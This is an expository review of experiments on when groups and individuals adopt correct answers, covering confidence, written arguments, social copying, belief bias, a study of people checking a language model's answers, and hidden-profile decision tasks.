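In the bat-and-ball problem, the check that confirms 5 cents also refutes 10 cents. In the stamp problem, the listener has one calculation that gives €20 and another that gives €10, and each looks fine by itself. She knows that one of them contains a mistake, but to find it she needs an explanation that the child with the right answer often can't give. So besides checking the right answer, a listener may need to see where her own reasoning went wrong, which can be much harder.

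### Confidence or argument

A correct member might persuade the group because her argument is good, or because knowing the answer makes her sound confident. Researchers have trouble separating these explanations because people with the right answer tend to be more confident. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The Social Influence of Confidence in Group Decision Making*, had pairs solve problems, including some easy mathematical ones. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, and seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

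Those seven pairs count against "truth wins" only if the less confident partner was right, because if both were wrong, neither had a correct answer for the pair to adopt. Still, the problems were easy, and a careful check of the more confident partner's answer should often have exposed the mistake. Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective tasks than on judgmental ones. One would expect the opposite if people stopped caring about confidence once a proof was available.

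Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, studied when members who have the correct solution demonstrate it to the group. They assumed that groups want to be right but also want to finish quickly. A correct majority can just point out that most people agree, whereas a correct minority has to explain its solution. As they predicted, correct minorities were more likely than correct majorities to demonstrate the solution, both in what people said they would do and in real discussions that the researchers observed. Members also demonstrated solutions more often when the group had a goal that encouraged learning.

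But Aramovich and Larson found that people who were the only ones with the right answer tended not to express it when they weren't very confident in it. During the discussions, confidence affected which answer people preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. When a lone correct member stays silent, the failure is easy to miss because the group never hears the right answer and so never rejects it. The other members' ability to check the answer then makes no difference.

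Trouche and colleagues reply that some of these unsure members may have been guessing. People who guess on a multiple-choice question are sometimes right, but they tend to have low confidence and no argument, so their failure to persuade anybody is weak evidence about whether good arguments work. In their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it came with a sound justification, and confidence mattered much less. In four of the 11 groups that solved the marriage puzzle, the most confident member had the wrong answer. On the children's first two problems, the member with the right answer wasn't the single most confident one in 12 cases, and the group got the right answer in 11 of them. On the stamp problem, the group succeeded in only four of seven such cases.

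These numbers are small, but they show that an argument can outweigh confidence. They don't show that it usually does, and Trouche and colleagues don't claim that it does for every problem. They looked for problems on which arguments were most likely to be the main influence, reasoning that if confidence mattered even there, it would probably matter at least as much elsewhere. Both sides may well be right. Someone who has a short proof, understands it and speaks up will usually persuade the group, even when others are more confident. But someone who has the answer without quite trusting it may say nothing, and if they can't explain it, the group may follow whoever sounds surest.

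In a 1993 experiment, Levin and Druyan found that confident children with a wrong answer to a physics problem won over their classmates. Trouche and colleagues object that solving the problem required the distinction between ordinary and angular speed, which these 13-year-olds had presumably never met. The answer was therefore demonstrable to a physicist but not to the children, and given what they knew, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better. If so, the children were judging arguments sensibly, but that wouldn't have helped a classmate who happened to be right.

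### Recognizing a truth and rejecting an error

Groups may be better at rejecting wrong answers than at recognizing right ones. In the first rule-guessing experiment of *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups recognized correct rules only about as well as the second-best of four people who worked separately, but they matched the best of the four at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence. This makes sense, because a single example can refute a rule but not prove it. In the second experiment, with more time and a different arrangement of the evidence, groups matched the best of the separate individuals at both.

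As the groups in the first experiment received more information, they disagreed more. They responded by voting less, taking turns more and proposing more rules that no member had brought to the discussion. Very few of these new rules were correct. The online groups with the four cards, however, often found a correct answer that no member had started with. Whether discussion produces good new answers therefore seems to depend heavily on the problem. Four cards allow only 16 possible selections, and a group can test each card separately.

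Rejecting an error is much harder when the group has to invent the counterexample. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. One of the arguments went roughly like this:

> There are no writers who are actresses, but some famous women are actresses. So there must be writers who aren't famous women.

The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If every writer were a famous woman who didn't act, both premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false. To reject the argument, somebody has to imagine a situation like this, and people who already believe the conclusion have little reason to look for one. Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

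In the first study, 119 students worked alone and 120 worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments (81% correct against 68%) but not on invalid ones (70% against 74%). They did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (50% against 61%). Massolo and colleagues suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and stop once they find one. Several people looking together are more likely to find one, which would make groups more likely to accept an invalid argument. The studies didn't test this explanation directly.

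The evidence that groups did worse is weaker than the reported *p* of 0.014 suggests. The statistical test appears to treat the 120 students in groups as 120 separate observations, though students who worked together had to give the same answers. With three to five members each, there can have been only 24 to 40 groups, so the difference could more easily be due to chance. In a second study, 115 students answered alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups again did slightly worse than individuals on believable but invalid arguments, but the difference wasn't significant. It is safer to say that discussion didn't help with these arguments than that it hurt.

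Some of the improvement on valid arguments may come from a greater readiness to say "it follows" rather than from better logic. Groups in the first study said "it follows" more often than individuals for three of the four kinds of argument. The exception was invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which both groups and individuals usually rejected. Someone who says "it follows" more often will get more valid arguments right and more invalid ones wrong, even if their reasoning hasn't improved.

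### When the group agrees and its members don't

Some members of a group may privately disagree with its joint answer. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, tried to measure this with a question about the climate. Participants learned that emissions add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, while oceans and plants absorb it. They then saw a scenario in which the concentration rises and levels off by 2100, and chose which of four graphs of emissions would produce it. Emissions have to fall until they equal absorption, just as the water in a bath keeps rising until the tap runs no faster than the drain. Many people mistakenly think emissions only have to level off too.

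After answering alone, participants spent ten minutes in an anonymous online chat, either in pairs or in groups of four. They could read each other's first answers and explanations. At the end they gave a joint answer. The researchers then privately asked anyone who would not have picked the group's answer which one they would have chosen.

| | Correct alone, before | Correct jointly | Correct privately, after |
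|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | 52.5% | 65% | 52.5% |
| 20 groups of four | 41.3% | 75% | 61.3% |

The joint answers of the groups of four come close to "truth wins". Fifteen of these groups contained a correct member, and 13 of those 15 gave the right answer, as did two groups with no correct member. But the 15 successful groups had 60 members, and only 49 of all 80 participants in groups of four privately chose the right graph afterwards. So at least 11 people privately chose a wrong graph even though their group had given the right answer. The pairs look worse. Their joint answers were right more often than their members had been before, but with only 20 pairs the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their members' private answers were no more accurate afterwards.

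This result calls for caution, partly because the private question is ambiguous. A person who had changed her mind might take it to mean what she would have chosen without the discussion, and truthfully report her old answer. In that case the private figures would understate how many people the discussion persuaded. A plain "Which graph do you now think is right?" would have been better. Still, answers to the same question clearly improved in the groups of four, so the wording can't have hidden every change of mind.

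Scientific American describes an experiment by Laughlin in which groups of three, four and five outperformed individuals, while pairs did no better than two people working separately. This may be because a pair has nobody to judge between them when they disagree, and one may give way just to finish. A third person can take a side or ask for the argument again. In one of Xie and colleagues' groups of four, two members together corrected a third who thought the concentration would fall as emissions approached absorption. The groups of four raised an average of 2.3 different lines of reasoning, about twice as many as the pairs.

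The researchers told people who spent the ten minutes alone to question their assumptions and consider alternatives, but 80% typed nothing, and their accuracy didn't change. Discussion at least gives people a reason to look again at a problem they feel they have already solved.

### Why a member switched

A group's joint answer doesn't show why its members agreed on it. Suppose one member of a group of four starts with the correct answer and the other three come to agree with her. One may have understood the proof, another may have trusted her because she sounded sure, and the third may have noticed that everyone else had switched and gone along to avoid an argument. Researchers would count this as a group in which truth won, whatever the members' reasons. Asking for private answers afterwards can reveal someone who gave in only publicly, but it can't distinguish someone who understood the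 proof from someone who believes the answer because a confident person gave it.

Researchers can partly rule out copying by comparing people who discuss a problem with people who only see each other's answers. Mercier and Claidière describe an earlier experiment, with groups of 11 to 25, in which some people could talk with their neighbors and others could only see their neighbors' written answers. Accuracy rose faster with discussion, so the people who talked weren't just copying answers. They might still have been responding to how confidently their neighbors spoke.

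Transfer problems are a better test of understanding, because someone who has only copied an answer can't use it on a new problem. After the marriage puzzle, each student in Trouche and colleagues' third experiment worked on two more puzzles alone. In one, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. Does anyone without a dog live just below someone with a dog? The answer is yes whether or not the person on the third floor has a dog, by the same two-case argument. The other puzzle looks similar, but its answer can't be determined, so students who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. In all, 39% of students got both right, compared with the 22% who had solved the marriage puzzle alone.

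Of the 55 students whose groups had agreed on the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. This is good evidence that many people learned something from the discussion, but 19 of the 55 had already found the answer by themselves. If all 19 solved both new puzzles, only 12 of the 36 who had changed their minds did; otherwise, more did. A student can follow an argument about Linda's marriage and fail to see that it applies to a dog on the third floor, so some who failed the new puzzles may still have understood the original one.

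In the children's experiment, the experimenter also explained one of the three problems to each class. Afterwards, between 55% and 57% of the children solved a new version of the explained problem. Among children whose group had included somebody with the right answer, 63% solved a new version of the bird problem, 56% the book problem and 44% the stamp problem. None of these figures differed significantly from those for the experimenter's explanation. The comparison somewhat favours the groups, because a larger share of the children in these groups had already solved the original problem. It still suggests that classmates who know the answer can explain it about as well as an adult, at least for the first two problems.

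Even when someone solves a transfer problem, understanding may not be what changed her mind. She may have given in to a confident speaker first and understood the answer later in the discussion.

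## Experiments that give individuals a second chance to answer

Researchers can learn more about why people switch answers by testing parts of a conversation separately. They ask a person to answer alone, show her one thing, such as her neighbors' answers or a written argument, and then ask her again. If she switches, either what she saw changed her mind or she used the extra time to think.

### Seeing only what others answered

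In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) gave five groups of 20 people the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. In one of these, people had to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though most people think of 100 first. Everyone answered each problem five times and earned money for every correct answer. From the second try on, people in four of the groups could see what their neighbors in a computer network had entered, but not whether it was right. People in the fifth group had no neighbors.

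In three of the four networks, correct answers spread, and people improved more over their five tries than those without neighbors did. Better-connected people also tended to end up with more correct answers. But on the next problem, people with neighbors gave first answers that were no better than those of people without neighbors. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that people copied correct answers without copying the careful thinking behind them, and call this an "unreflective copying bias".

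"Unreflective" seems too strong. At the start, the most common wrong answer outnumbered the correct one on all three problems, according to figures in Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*. Between 31% and 57% of people gave it, against 20% to 28% who were right. Anyone copying blindly would usually have copied the wrong answer. The people who switched must have had some way of telling which answer was better, and the likeliest is that they tried it out, since 5 cents passes a test that 10 cents fails. (They may also have noticed that the people who answered "5" never changed their minds.)

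Someone who checks an answer in this way may still be no better prepared for the widget problem. Rahwan and colleagues say that the three problems share no trick that a person could learn from one and use on another. Their result therefore shows that people did not become more careful in general, but they may still have understood the answers they adopted. To test whether they did, the researchers would have needed a transfer problem, like the puzzle about dogs on different floors.

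*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) reports a more discouraging result from the experiment that Mercier and Claidière describe. The 226 participants, first-year psychology students in Lyon, worked on the bat-and-ball problem and the marriage puzzle. They first wrote down five answers alone, over a little more than four minutes. Then participants in six groups talked with their neighbors, while those in the other six silently looked at their neighbors' answers.

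In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 2.5 each minute on both problems. In the silent groups, the odds barely changed on the marriage puzzle. On the bat and ball problem they rose by about 16% a minute, but they had been rising by about 40% a minute before the students could see anyone's answers, so seeing the answers apparently added nothing. One group that talked had no correct answers when the discussion began and none when it ended, but in another the correct answer spread from only two of the 14 students.

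### People who admit they are not sure

An experiment by Girard and colleagues, described in a draft manuscript, separates people who start with a wrong answer from people who know they don't know the answer. They gave 52 students five questions and ten chances to answer each. Two questions were logical (the widgets problem and a version of the four-card problem) and three were factual. After each round, the students saw how many of their neighbors had chosen each option. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I am not sure" earned 6, so a student trying to earn the most money should have picked an answer only if she thought it was more than 60% likely to be right.

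About 90% of those who were right in the first round were also right in the last, compared with about 50% of those who began unsure and about 25% of those who began with a wrong answer. This looks like good evidence that people learn from others mainly when they admit their own ignorance, and Girard and colleagues interpret it that way.

However, some of the unsure students' advantage comes from the questions they were unsure about. The 25% and 50% pool all five questions, and the students who were unsure were mostly answering different questions from the students who were wrong. One factual question asked for the name of a film character. Another asked whether a picture had more black or white dots, which nobody could tell by looking, but the students knew that the researchers had told somebody in the group the answer. These two questions accounted for more than half of the "not sure" first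 answers and less than a fifth of the wrong ones. Groups also did best on these questions, with about 80% of the students right by the end, because a student who didn't know the answer could sensibly wait for a sign from someone who did.

The students also chose whether to say "not sure", so those who did may have been more cautious, or better at noticing when an answer feels right for no good reason. A confident person told to doubt herself might not learn as much as they did.

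Still, starting out wrong seems worse for a group than starting out unsure. On both the cards and the dots, only a quarter of the students were right in the first round. On the dots, most of the others were unsure, and by the tenth round 82% of all students had the correct answer. On the cards, 46% of the students began with the wrong answer, and the share who were right went from 25% to 27%. Girard and colleagues call a question "tricky" when many people answer it confidently and wrongly, and they argue that trickiness does more than difficulty to keep this kind of group from reaching the correct answer.

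### Why the results differ

Rahwan and Girard both used the widgets problem. In Rahwan's sessions, the correct answer started well behind but still took over in three of the four networks. In Girard's sessions, whichever answer was ahead at the start won.

Girard and colleagues suspect that the answer format explains why their results differed from Rahwan's. Rahwan's participants typed a number, and a person who sees "5 minutes" on her screen can check it. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, each machine makes one in that time, so 100 machines would make 100. Girard's students chose between "at least 50 minutes" and "less than 50 minutes". A student can't check "less than 50 minutes" by putting it back into the problem, so she has to find the answer herself. The problem is just as hard to solve in both experiments, but the correct answer is much easier to check in Rahwan's. This explanation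 came after the fact, and the experiments differed in other ways too. Rahwan paid for every correct answer, while Girard paid for only two of the ten. Girard's students also had at most 30 seconds for each round after the first. They had twice as many rounds, but on the widget problem the correct answer still lost when it started in the minority.

The format can't explain the silent groups in Lyon, because those students also wrote down a number for the price of the ball. But Claidière and colleagues describe no reward for being right, and their students had already spent more than four minutes on the problem alone, so anyone who could catch the mistake with a little more thought probably had. The seating may also have mattered. In a grid of chairs, a student's neighbors are mostly one another's neighbors, so the grid somewhat resembles the tightly clustered network, the only one of Rahwan's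 four in which correct answers failed to spread. These explanations are guesses, since the experiments differ in all of these ways at once.

### One written argument

Trouche and colleagues wanted to know how well an argument could persuade people without a speaker present. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the same three problems that Rahwan used. After each problem, they read a printed argument from an earlier participant, which the researchers had lightly edited. One argument for the answer 5 cents only worked through the two sums that confirm it. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, and none contained a phrase such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Readers knew only that the writer had taken part in the same experiment.

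Trouche and colleagues then ran experiments online using the marriage puzzle. In one version, people read arguments for both answers. In another, the researchers picked five arguments for each answer at random, in case they had unwittingly chosen a good one before.

| Problem and argument | Wrong at first, switched to the correct answer | Correct at first, switched away |
|---|---|---|
| Three short problems, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
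| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

(The first row counts occasions, since each student answered three problems.)

The last column shows that nobody abandoned a correct answer in 79 cases. Some would have if people simply gave way to whatever they had just read. Most of those who switched on the marriage puzzle also seem to have understood why. In the two versions with a single opposing argument, 100 of the 106 who switched could justify their new answer, though having just read a justification must have helped.

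People might accept an argument that goes through two cases just because it sounds clever. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed one word of the question, so that it asked whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. If the woman in the middle is married, then the married man looking at her fits the description, but if she isn't, nobody does. The correct answer is therefore "cannot be determined", which was the intuitive but wrong answer to the original question. The researchers showed people the same argument for "yes" as before, and only one of the 26 who had answered correctly switched to "yes".

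So the argument persuades when it is sound and fails when it isn't, even with nearly the same wording. But this was a fairly easy test. An argument about a married person looking at an *unmarried* one doesn't address the new question, so a reader could reject it without following the logic. A bad argument is more worrying when it addresses the right question but contains a hidden mistake, such as the calculation that gives €10 for the stamp.

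Confidence had little to do with who switched. Trouche and colleagues divided the people who had got the marriage puzzle wrong into a more confident and a less confident half. After reading the opposing argument, 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half switched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who rated their own reason more highly were significantly more likely to switch than those who rated theirs lower (46% against 30%).

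This can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who is surer of her answer needs better evidence to give it up, but a proof that she can follow is extremely good evidence. If right answers were a thousand times as likely as wrong ones to pass her check, a rival answer that passed would have a 98% chance of being right, even if she had started out 95% sure of her own. Whether she switches would then depend mainly on whether she can follow the argument. People who think well of their own reasons may just have looked at the problem more closely.

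About half of the people who read the argument on paper kept their wrong answers, while groups discussing the same puzzle nearly always adopted the correct answer if a member had it. If discussion gave each listener only an even chance of switching, a lone correct member would succeed half the time in the earlier voting model, far less often than in the actual groups. Trouche and colleagues point out that people in a conversation can rephrase an argument and answer objections, while readers had only the fixed text.

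### Complete and incomplete arguments

The most direct evidence about checking comes from an experiment that kept the problem the same and varied the argument. Claidière and colleagues gave 295 people the marriage puzzle online, then showed each an earlier participant's argument for the correct answer. Half read an argument that went through both cases, one where the woman in the middle is married and one where she is not. The others read an incomplete argument, such as a remark that the answer would be true whether or not she was married. That remark is correct and contains the key idea, but readers have to work out the two cases themselves.

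Among people who had started with the intuitive wrong answer, 49.6% switched after reading a complete argument and 22.2% after reading an incomplete one. The puzzle was equally hard for both groups, so the difference comes from what they read. The missing steps may not be the only cause, because people who write incomplete arguments may also write less clearly or sound less careful, and the researchers used only three such arguments. But of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 (69%) wrote out the full proof when they wrote their own argument, about the same share as among those who had read it in full (66%). This suggests that the missing steps did matter, and that an incomplete argument mostly persuades people who can complete it.

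In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues tested whether an argument becomes less persuasive as people pass it on. They ran four chains, with 423 participants in all. People in each generation read a complete argument from the generation before, answered again and wrote their own argument. After eight generations, the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. The wording changed a lot, and some later versions were longer and clearer than what their writers had read, so participants had not just memorized the arguments.

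This result is impressive for a proof that most people don't find alone, but the researchers helped by passing on only complete arguments at every step, from people who had begun with the intuitive wrong answer and changed their minds. Outside the laboratory, nobody filters out the incomplete arguments. In the experiment with complete and incomplete arguments, a third of the people persuaded by a complete argument did not write a complete one themselves.

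Claidière and colleagues simulated what would happen without such help. In each generation, 10% of people find the correct argument alone. Everyone else hears *m* arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one is correct, accepts it and can repeat it with probability *t*. The share *s* of people who have the correct argument then settles where

> *s* = 0.1 + 0.9*t*(1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ)

If people hear only one argument each, *t* has to be about 0.9 before half of them end up with the correct answer. Claidière and colleagues measured a value of about 0.33 for a complete argument. At that value, the formula gives 14% if people hear one argument each, barely more than the 10% who need no help. It gives 29% if they hear three, and can't exceed 40% however many they hear. The model is pessimistic in assuming that a person who fails to follow one correct argument gains nothing from hearing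 another, since a second explanation often works in conversation.

### Majorities and authorities

Claidière and colleagues also used the marriage puzzle to compare arguments with other reasons people change their minds. They told some people how 50 earlier participants had answered, 45 one way and 5 the other. They told others the correct answer, speaking as the experimenters. The table shows these results alongside those for complete and incomplete arguments.

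| What people saw after getting the puzzle wrong | Switched to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the correct answer | 0% |
| An incomplete argument | 22% |
| A complete argument | 50% |
| Arguments for both answers, most participants wrong | 47% |
| Arguments for both answers, most participants right | 62% |
| The experimenters say which answer is correct | 39% |
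| The experimenters say so and give a complete argument | 78% |

It is remarkable that nobody in the first row switched to the answer given by 45 out of 50 people. However, only about 30 people were in that position, so the result is compatible with as many as one person in ten following such a majority. Ignoring the majority could also be reasonable, since people who suspected a trick question might have expected most others to get it wrong. Adding the majority to an argument may have helped a little (62% against 47%), but with only 61 people in the comparison, the difference could be due to chance.

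Even when the experimenters announced the answer, 61% of the people who had got the puzzle wrong didn't accept it. Some may reasonably have suspected a trick. Those who did accept it often couldn't say why it was right. Only 7 of the 22 people who switched to it on the experimenters' word alone gave a complete argument, compared with 25 of the 40 who were also given one.

People who accept a correct answer on trust seldom persuade others of it. In a follow-up, Claidière and colleagues took some of the faulty arguments that these participants had written and showed them to 35 new people who had got the puzzle wrong. One of them ended up with the correct answer and a proper justification. Another 28 people read, as if from a fellow participant, "The experimenters told us that was the right answer". Four switched to the correct answer, and none of them could prove it. A group member who has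 copied the right answer probably can't explain it convincingly either.

Authority and argument together persuaded the most people, but this doesn't mean that either made the other more effective. If authority persuaded 39% and the argument independently persuaded 50%, about 69% would switch, and 78% of some 50 people isn't clearly more. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's standing to affect how hard listeners try to understand her reasons, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. They note that a valid mathematical proof convinces a competent audience even when it comes from a scoundrel. They also report an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, and trust didn't seem to change their judgment.

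### Checking an answer that somebody supplies

Some people who keep a wrong answer after reading a good argument may never check anything. Meyer and Frederick tested this with the bat-and-ball problem by making the mistake steadily harder to overlook. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem (2023)*, a blog post that quotes their paper at length, reports that 13% of one group solved the problem without help, and that a warning that many people miss it raised this to 23%. Across their experiments, the hint that 10 cents is *not* the answer helped more, by 16 to 23 percentage points.

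They then supplied the answer to a version in which the bat and ball together cost $110 and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. Asking about 2,000 people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5 more than doubled the share who got it right, but only to 31%. Another 1,000 people saw the words "The answer is $5" and an instruction to enter the number 5, and 77% did so.

People in the first version needed only the usual two sums to check the answer, but most of them missed it. Some were surely not reading, since nearly a quarter of people in the other version failed to type a number when told to, and Marginal Revolution notes that nobody earned anything for a correct answer. But if 23% of people in each version paid no attention and never got the answer right, then only 40% of the attentive people in the first version solved the problem with the answer in front of them.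 A suggestion that the answer "could be" $5 is weaker than a group member saying that it is, and some people may have taken it for a decoy.

The students in Paris did better with a printed argument, correcting 45% of their wrong answers, even though they could have worked out everything it contained about the bat and ball from the number alone. The comparison is loose because the populations and problems differ, but it suggests that a member with the right answer should work through the sums aloud rather than just say "5 cents, you can check it".

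Meyer and Frederick think that people who answer 10 cents do check their answer, but only roughly. A 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat differ by 90 cents, which is close enough to the required dollar that a rough check misses the error. If this is right, people should notice a bigger error more easily. Suppose the bat and ball still cost $1.10 together, but the bat costs only 10 cents more than the ball. Subtracting as before gives a $1.00 ball, which leaves 10 cents for the bat, even though the bat is supposed to cost more. When Meyer and Frederick reduced the difference in price, people slowed down, and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%.

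The algebra is the same whatever the difference in price, so changing that difference comes close to changing only how hard it is to check an answer. Specifically, it changes how easily a person can tell that her *own* answer is wrong. Recognizing this seems to be a large part of the difficulty, and merely slowing down doesn't remove it. In an experiment presented on a poster (Raoelison, 2019), people who received feedback on their answers to bat-and-ball problems took longer but did not do significantly better.

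### Refusing one's own argument

People may also examine an argument and reject it because it supports somebody else's answer. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. Everyone then saw the problems again, together with an answer and an explanation from "another participant", and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers told each person that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and explanation as the other participant's.

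About half of the people said afterwards that they had noticed something like this, and the researchers left them out. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same result (58%). In both experiments, people were more likely to reject their own argument if it supported a wrong answer (66% and 69%) than if it supported the correct one (41% and 43%).

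Trouche and colleagues emphasize the encouraging finding that people judge arguments more strictly, and better, when the arguments seem to come from someone else. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick first answer and then a reason for it. Having to give a reason led few of them to change their answers, and they were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. When the same reasons appeared to be a stranger's, participants could to some extent tell good reasons from bad ones.

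The results for correct answers are more discouraging for a correct member who wants to persuade others. Across the two experiments, 81 people chose the correct answer and explained it, and the researchers then attributed a wrong answer to them and showed them their own explanation as an argument against it. Thirty-four of them (42%) stuck with the wrong answer. They could almost certainly follow the argument, unless they had guessed the correct answer and written something vague to justify it. Apparently, they kept the wrong answer just because they believed it was their own.

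Some of the people who missed the trick probably weren't paying much attention, a possibility raised in *Discover's The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Those who missed it were right less often in the first place than those who noticed it. But others were probably reading with care, because people who paid no attention at all would have kept the answer on the screen equally often whether it was right or wrong, and those who missed the trick didn't. This mix would make 42% a poor estimate for a group of four people who are listening to one another.

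### Arguments for both answers when the reader lacks the knowledge

An ordinary adult can check the answers to all of these problems, at least in principle. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions that they mostly couldn't check, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They wanted to know how well people can judge the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed each one with a language model, and answered again. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's systems. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

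After the conversations, the participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time. On average, the odds they gave that answer grew by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, and still slightly more than doubled when it was wrong. They ended up with the correct answer on only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases the model had simply changed its answer during the conversation, but in 40 the participants had noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the correct answer from them.

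Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments from the model for each of the two answers. The researchers hoped this would make people less inclined to look only for reasons to agree. It made them more cautious about the model's answer, and they did better than the others when the model was wrong. But their accuracy over all questions wasn't significantly higher (73% against 69%), and the probabilities they gave were on average somewhat further from the truth.

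Trouche and colleagues had also shown people arguments for both answers to the marriage puzzle. Of the people with a wrong answer, 42% switched, and nobody with a correct one did. Readers of that puzzle can see for themselves which argument works, but someone who knows no contract law can choose between two plausible arguments only by how they sound or by what she already believes about the source. Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help her either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

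## Experiments on decisions where no proof is available

A hiring committee can collect facts about the candidates, but its members have no agreed way to decide how much experience makes up for a bad temper. Psychologists have studied judgmental tasks like this mostly with a puzzle they designed, in which the group as a whole has all the facts it needs but each member has a misleading selection of them.

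### A best choice that nobody can see alone

Three members have to choose between candidates A and B. Seven facts favor A (a1 to a7) and four favor B (b1 to b4), all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B, but only one of the facts for A.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
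| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| **The group together** | **a1 to a7** | **b1 to b4** | **A** |

All three come to the meeting preferring B. If they told one another everything, each would hear four new facts for A and none for B, and A would lead by seven facts to four. A task like this is called a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus (1985), who give this example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, point out that A is "best" only in the sense that most of the group's facts support it. A group that knew more might rightly prefer B.

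In a hidden profile task, usually nobody in the group has the correct answer at the start, so the group can succeed only if its members put their facts together and then change their minds.

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. In some of these groups, the selection of facts made B look better than A to everyone, and in the rest it made B look better to half the members and C to the other half. The researchers told everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Members then returned their sheets and discussed the candidates from memory.

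| What the members had read | Preferred A before the discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact | 67% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Selections that favored B | 25% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Selections that favored B for two members and C for two | 21% | 2 of 17 (12%) |

In the groups with selections favoring B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus had hoped that a split between B and C would make members look harder at the evidence and discover A, but it didn't. All seven groups that chose A despite the misleading selections included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. This resembles truth-supported wins, though seven groups are too few to establish a rule.

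One explanation is that the facts the group needs never come up. Suppose each member has a one-third chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a one-third chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Members also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, so facts in favor of A come up even less often. After the discussion, students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most students had already read them. They didn't remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, from which they could have learned something new.

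### Every fact and no group

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested whether individuals choose well once they have every fact. Working alone, people read partial information about a personnel decision, and then the record of an invented discussion in which the members exchanged every fact but reached no decision. Most of those whose first information had been misleading still missed the best option, which suggests that groups don't fail only because they leave facts out.

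In the record, though, whenever someone mentioned a fact that others also knew, the others confirmed it, and most of the confirmed facts supported the wrong option. Readers might have trusted these facts more because they were confirmed. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of the confirmations from that of the reader's own first choice. Students chose among three candidates for a professorship and then read a record in which the confirmed facts favored B. Of the students whose initial facts had favored C, 58% stayed with C, 19% moved to B and 23% chose A, the best candidate. Of those whose initial facts had favored B, 58% also stayed with their first choice, so the confirmations don't seem to have made it any harder to give up.

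In a second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues also removed the conversation. They divided the facts among three plain lists, each of which made the worst candidate look best, and told everyone that one candidate was clearly the best when all the facts were considered.

| What the students did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one complete list, then chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Read the three partial lists together, then chose | 14 of 18 (78%) |
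| Read one partial list, named a favorite, read the other two lists, then chose | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Read one partial list each, named a favorite, then decided in groups of three | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |

The students in the two middle rows received the same lists. Most students who read the lists together chose well, even though the misleading facts appeared on all three and the repetition might have given those facts extra weight. The others did worse because they formed a preference from the first list before they saw the rest. The researchers had also labeled that list "your information", which may have made students slightly more attached to it.

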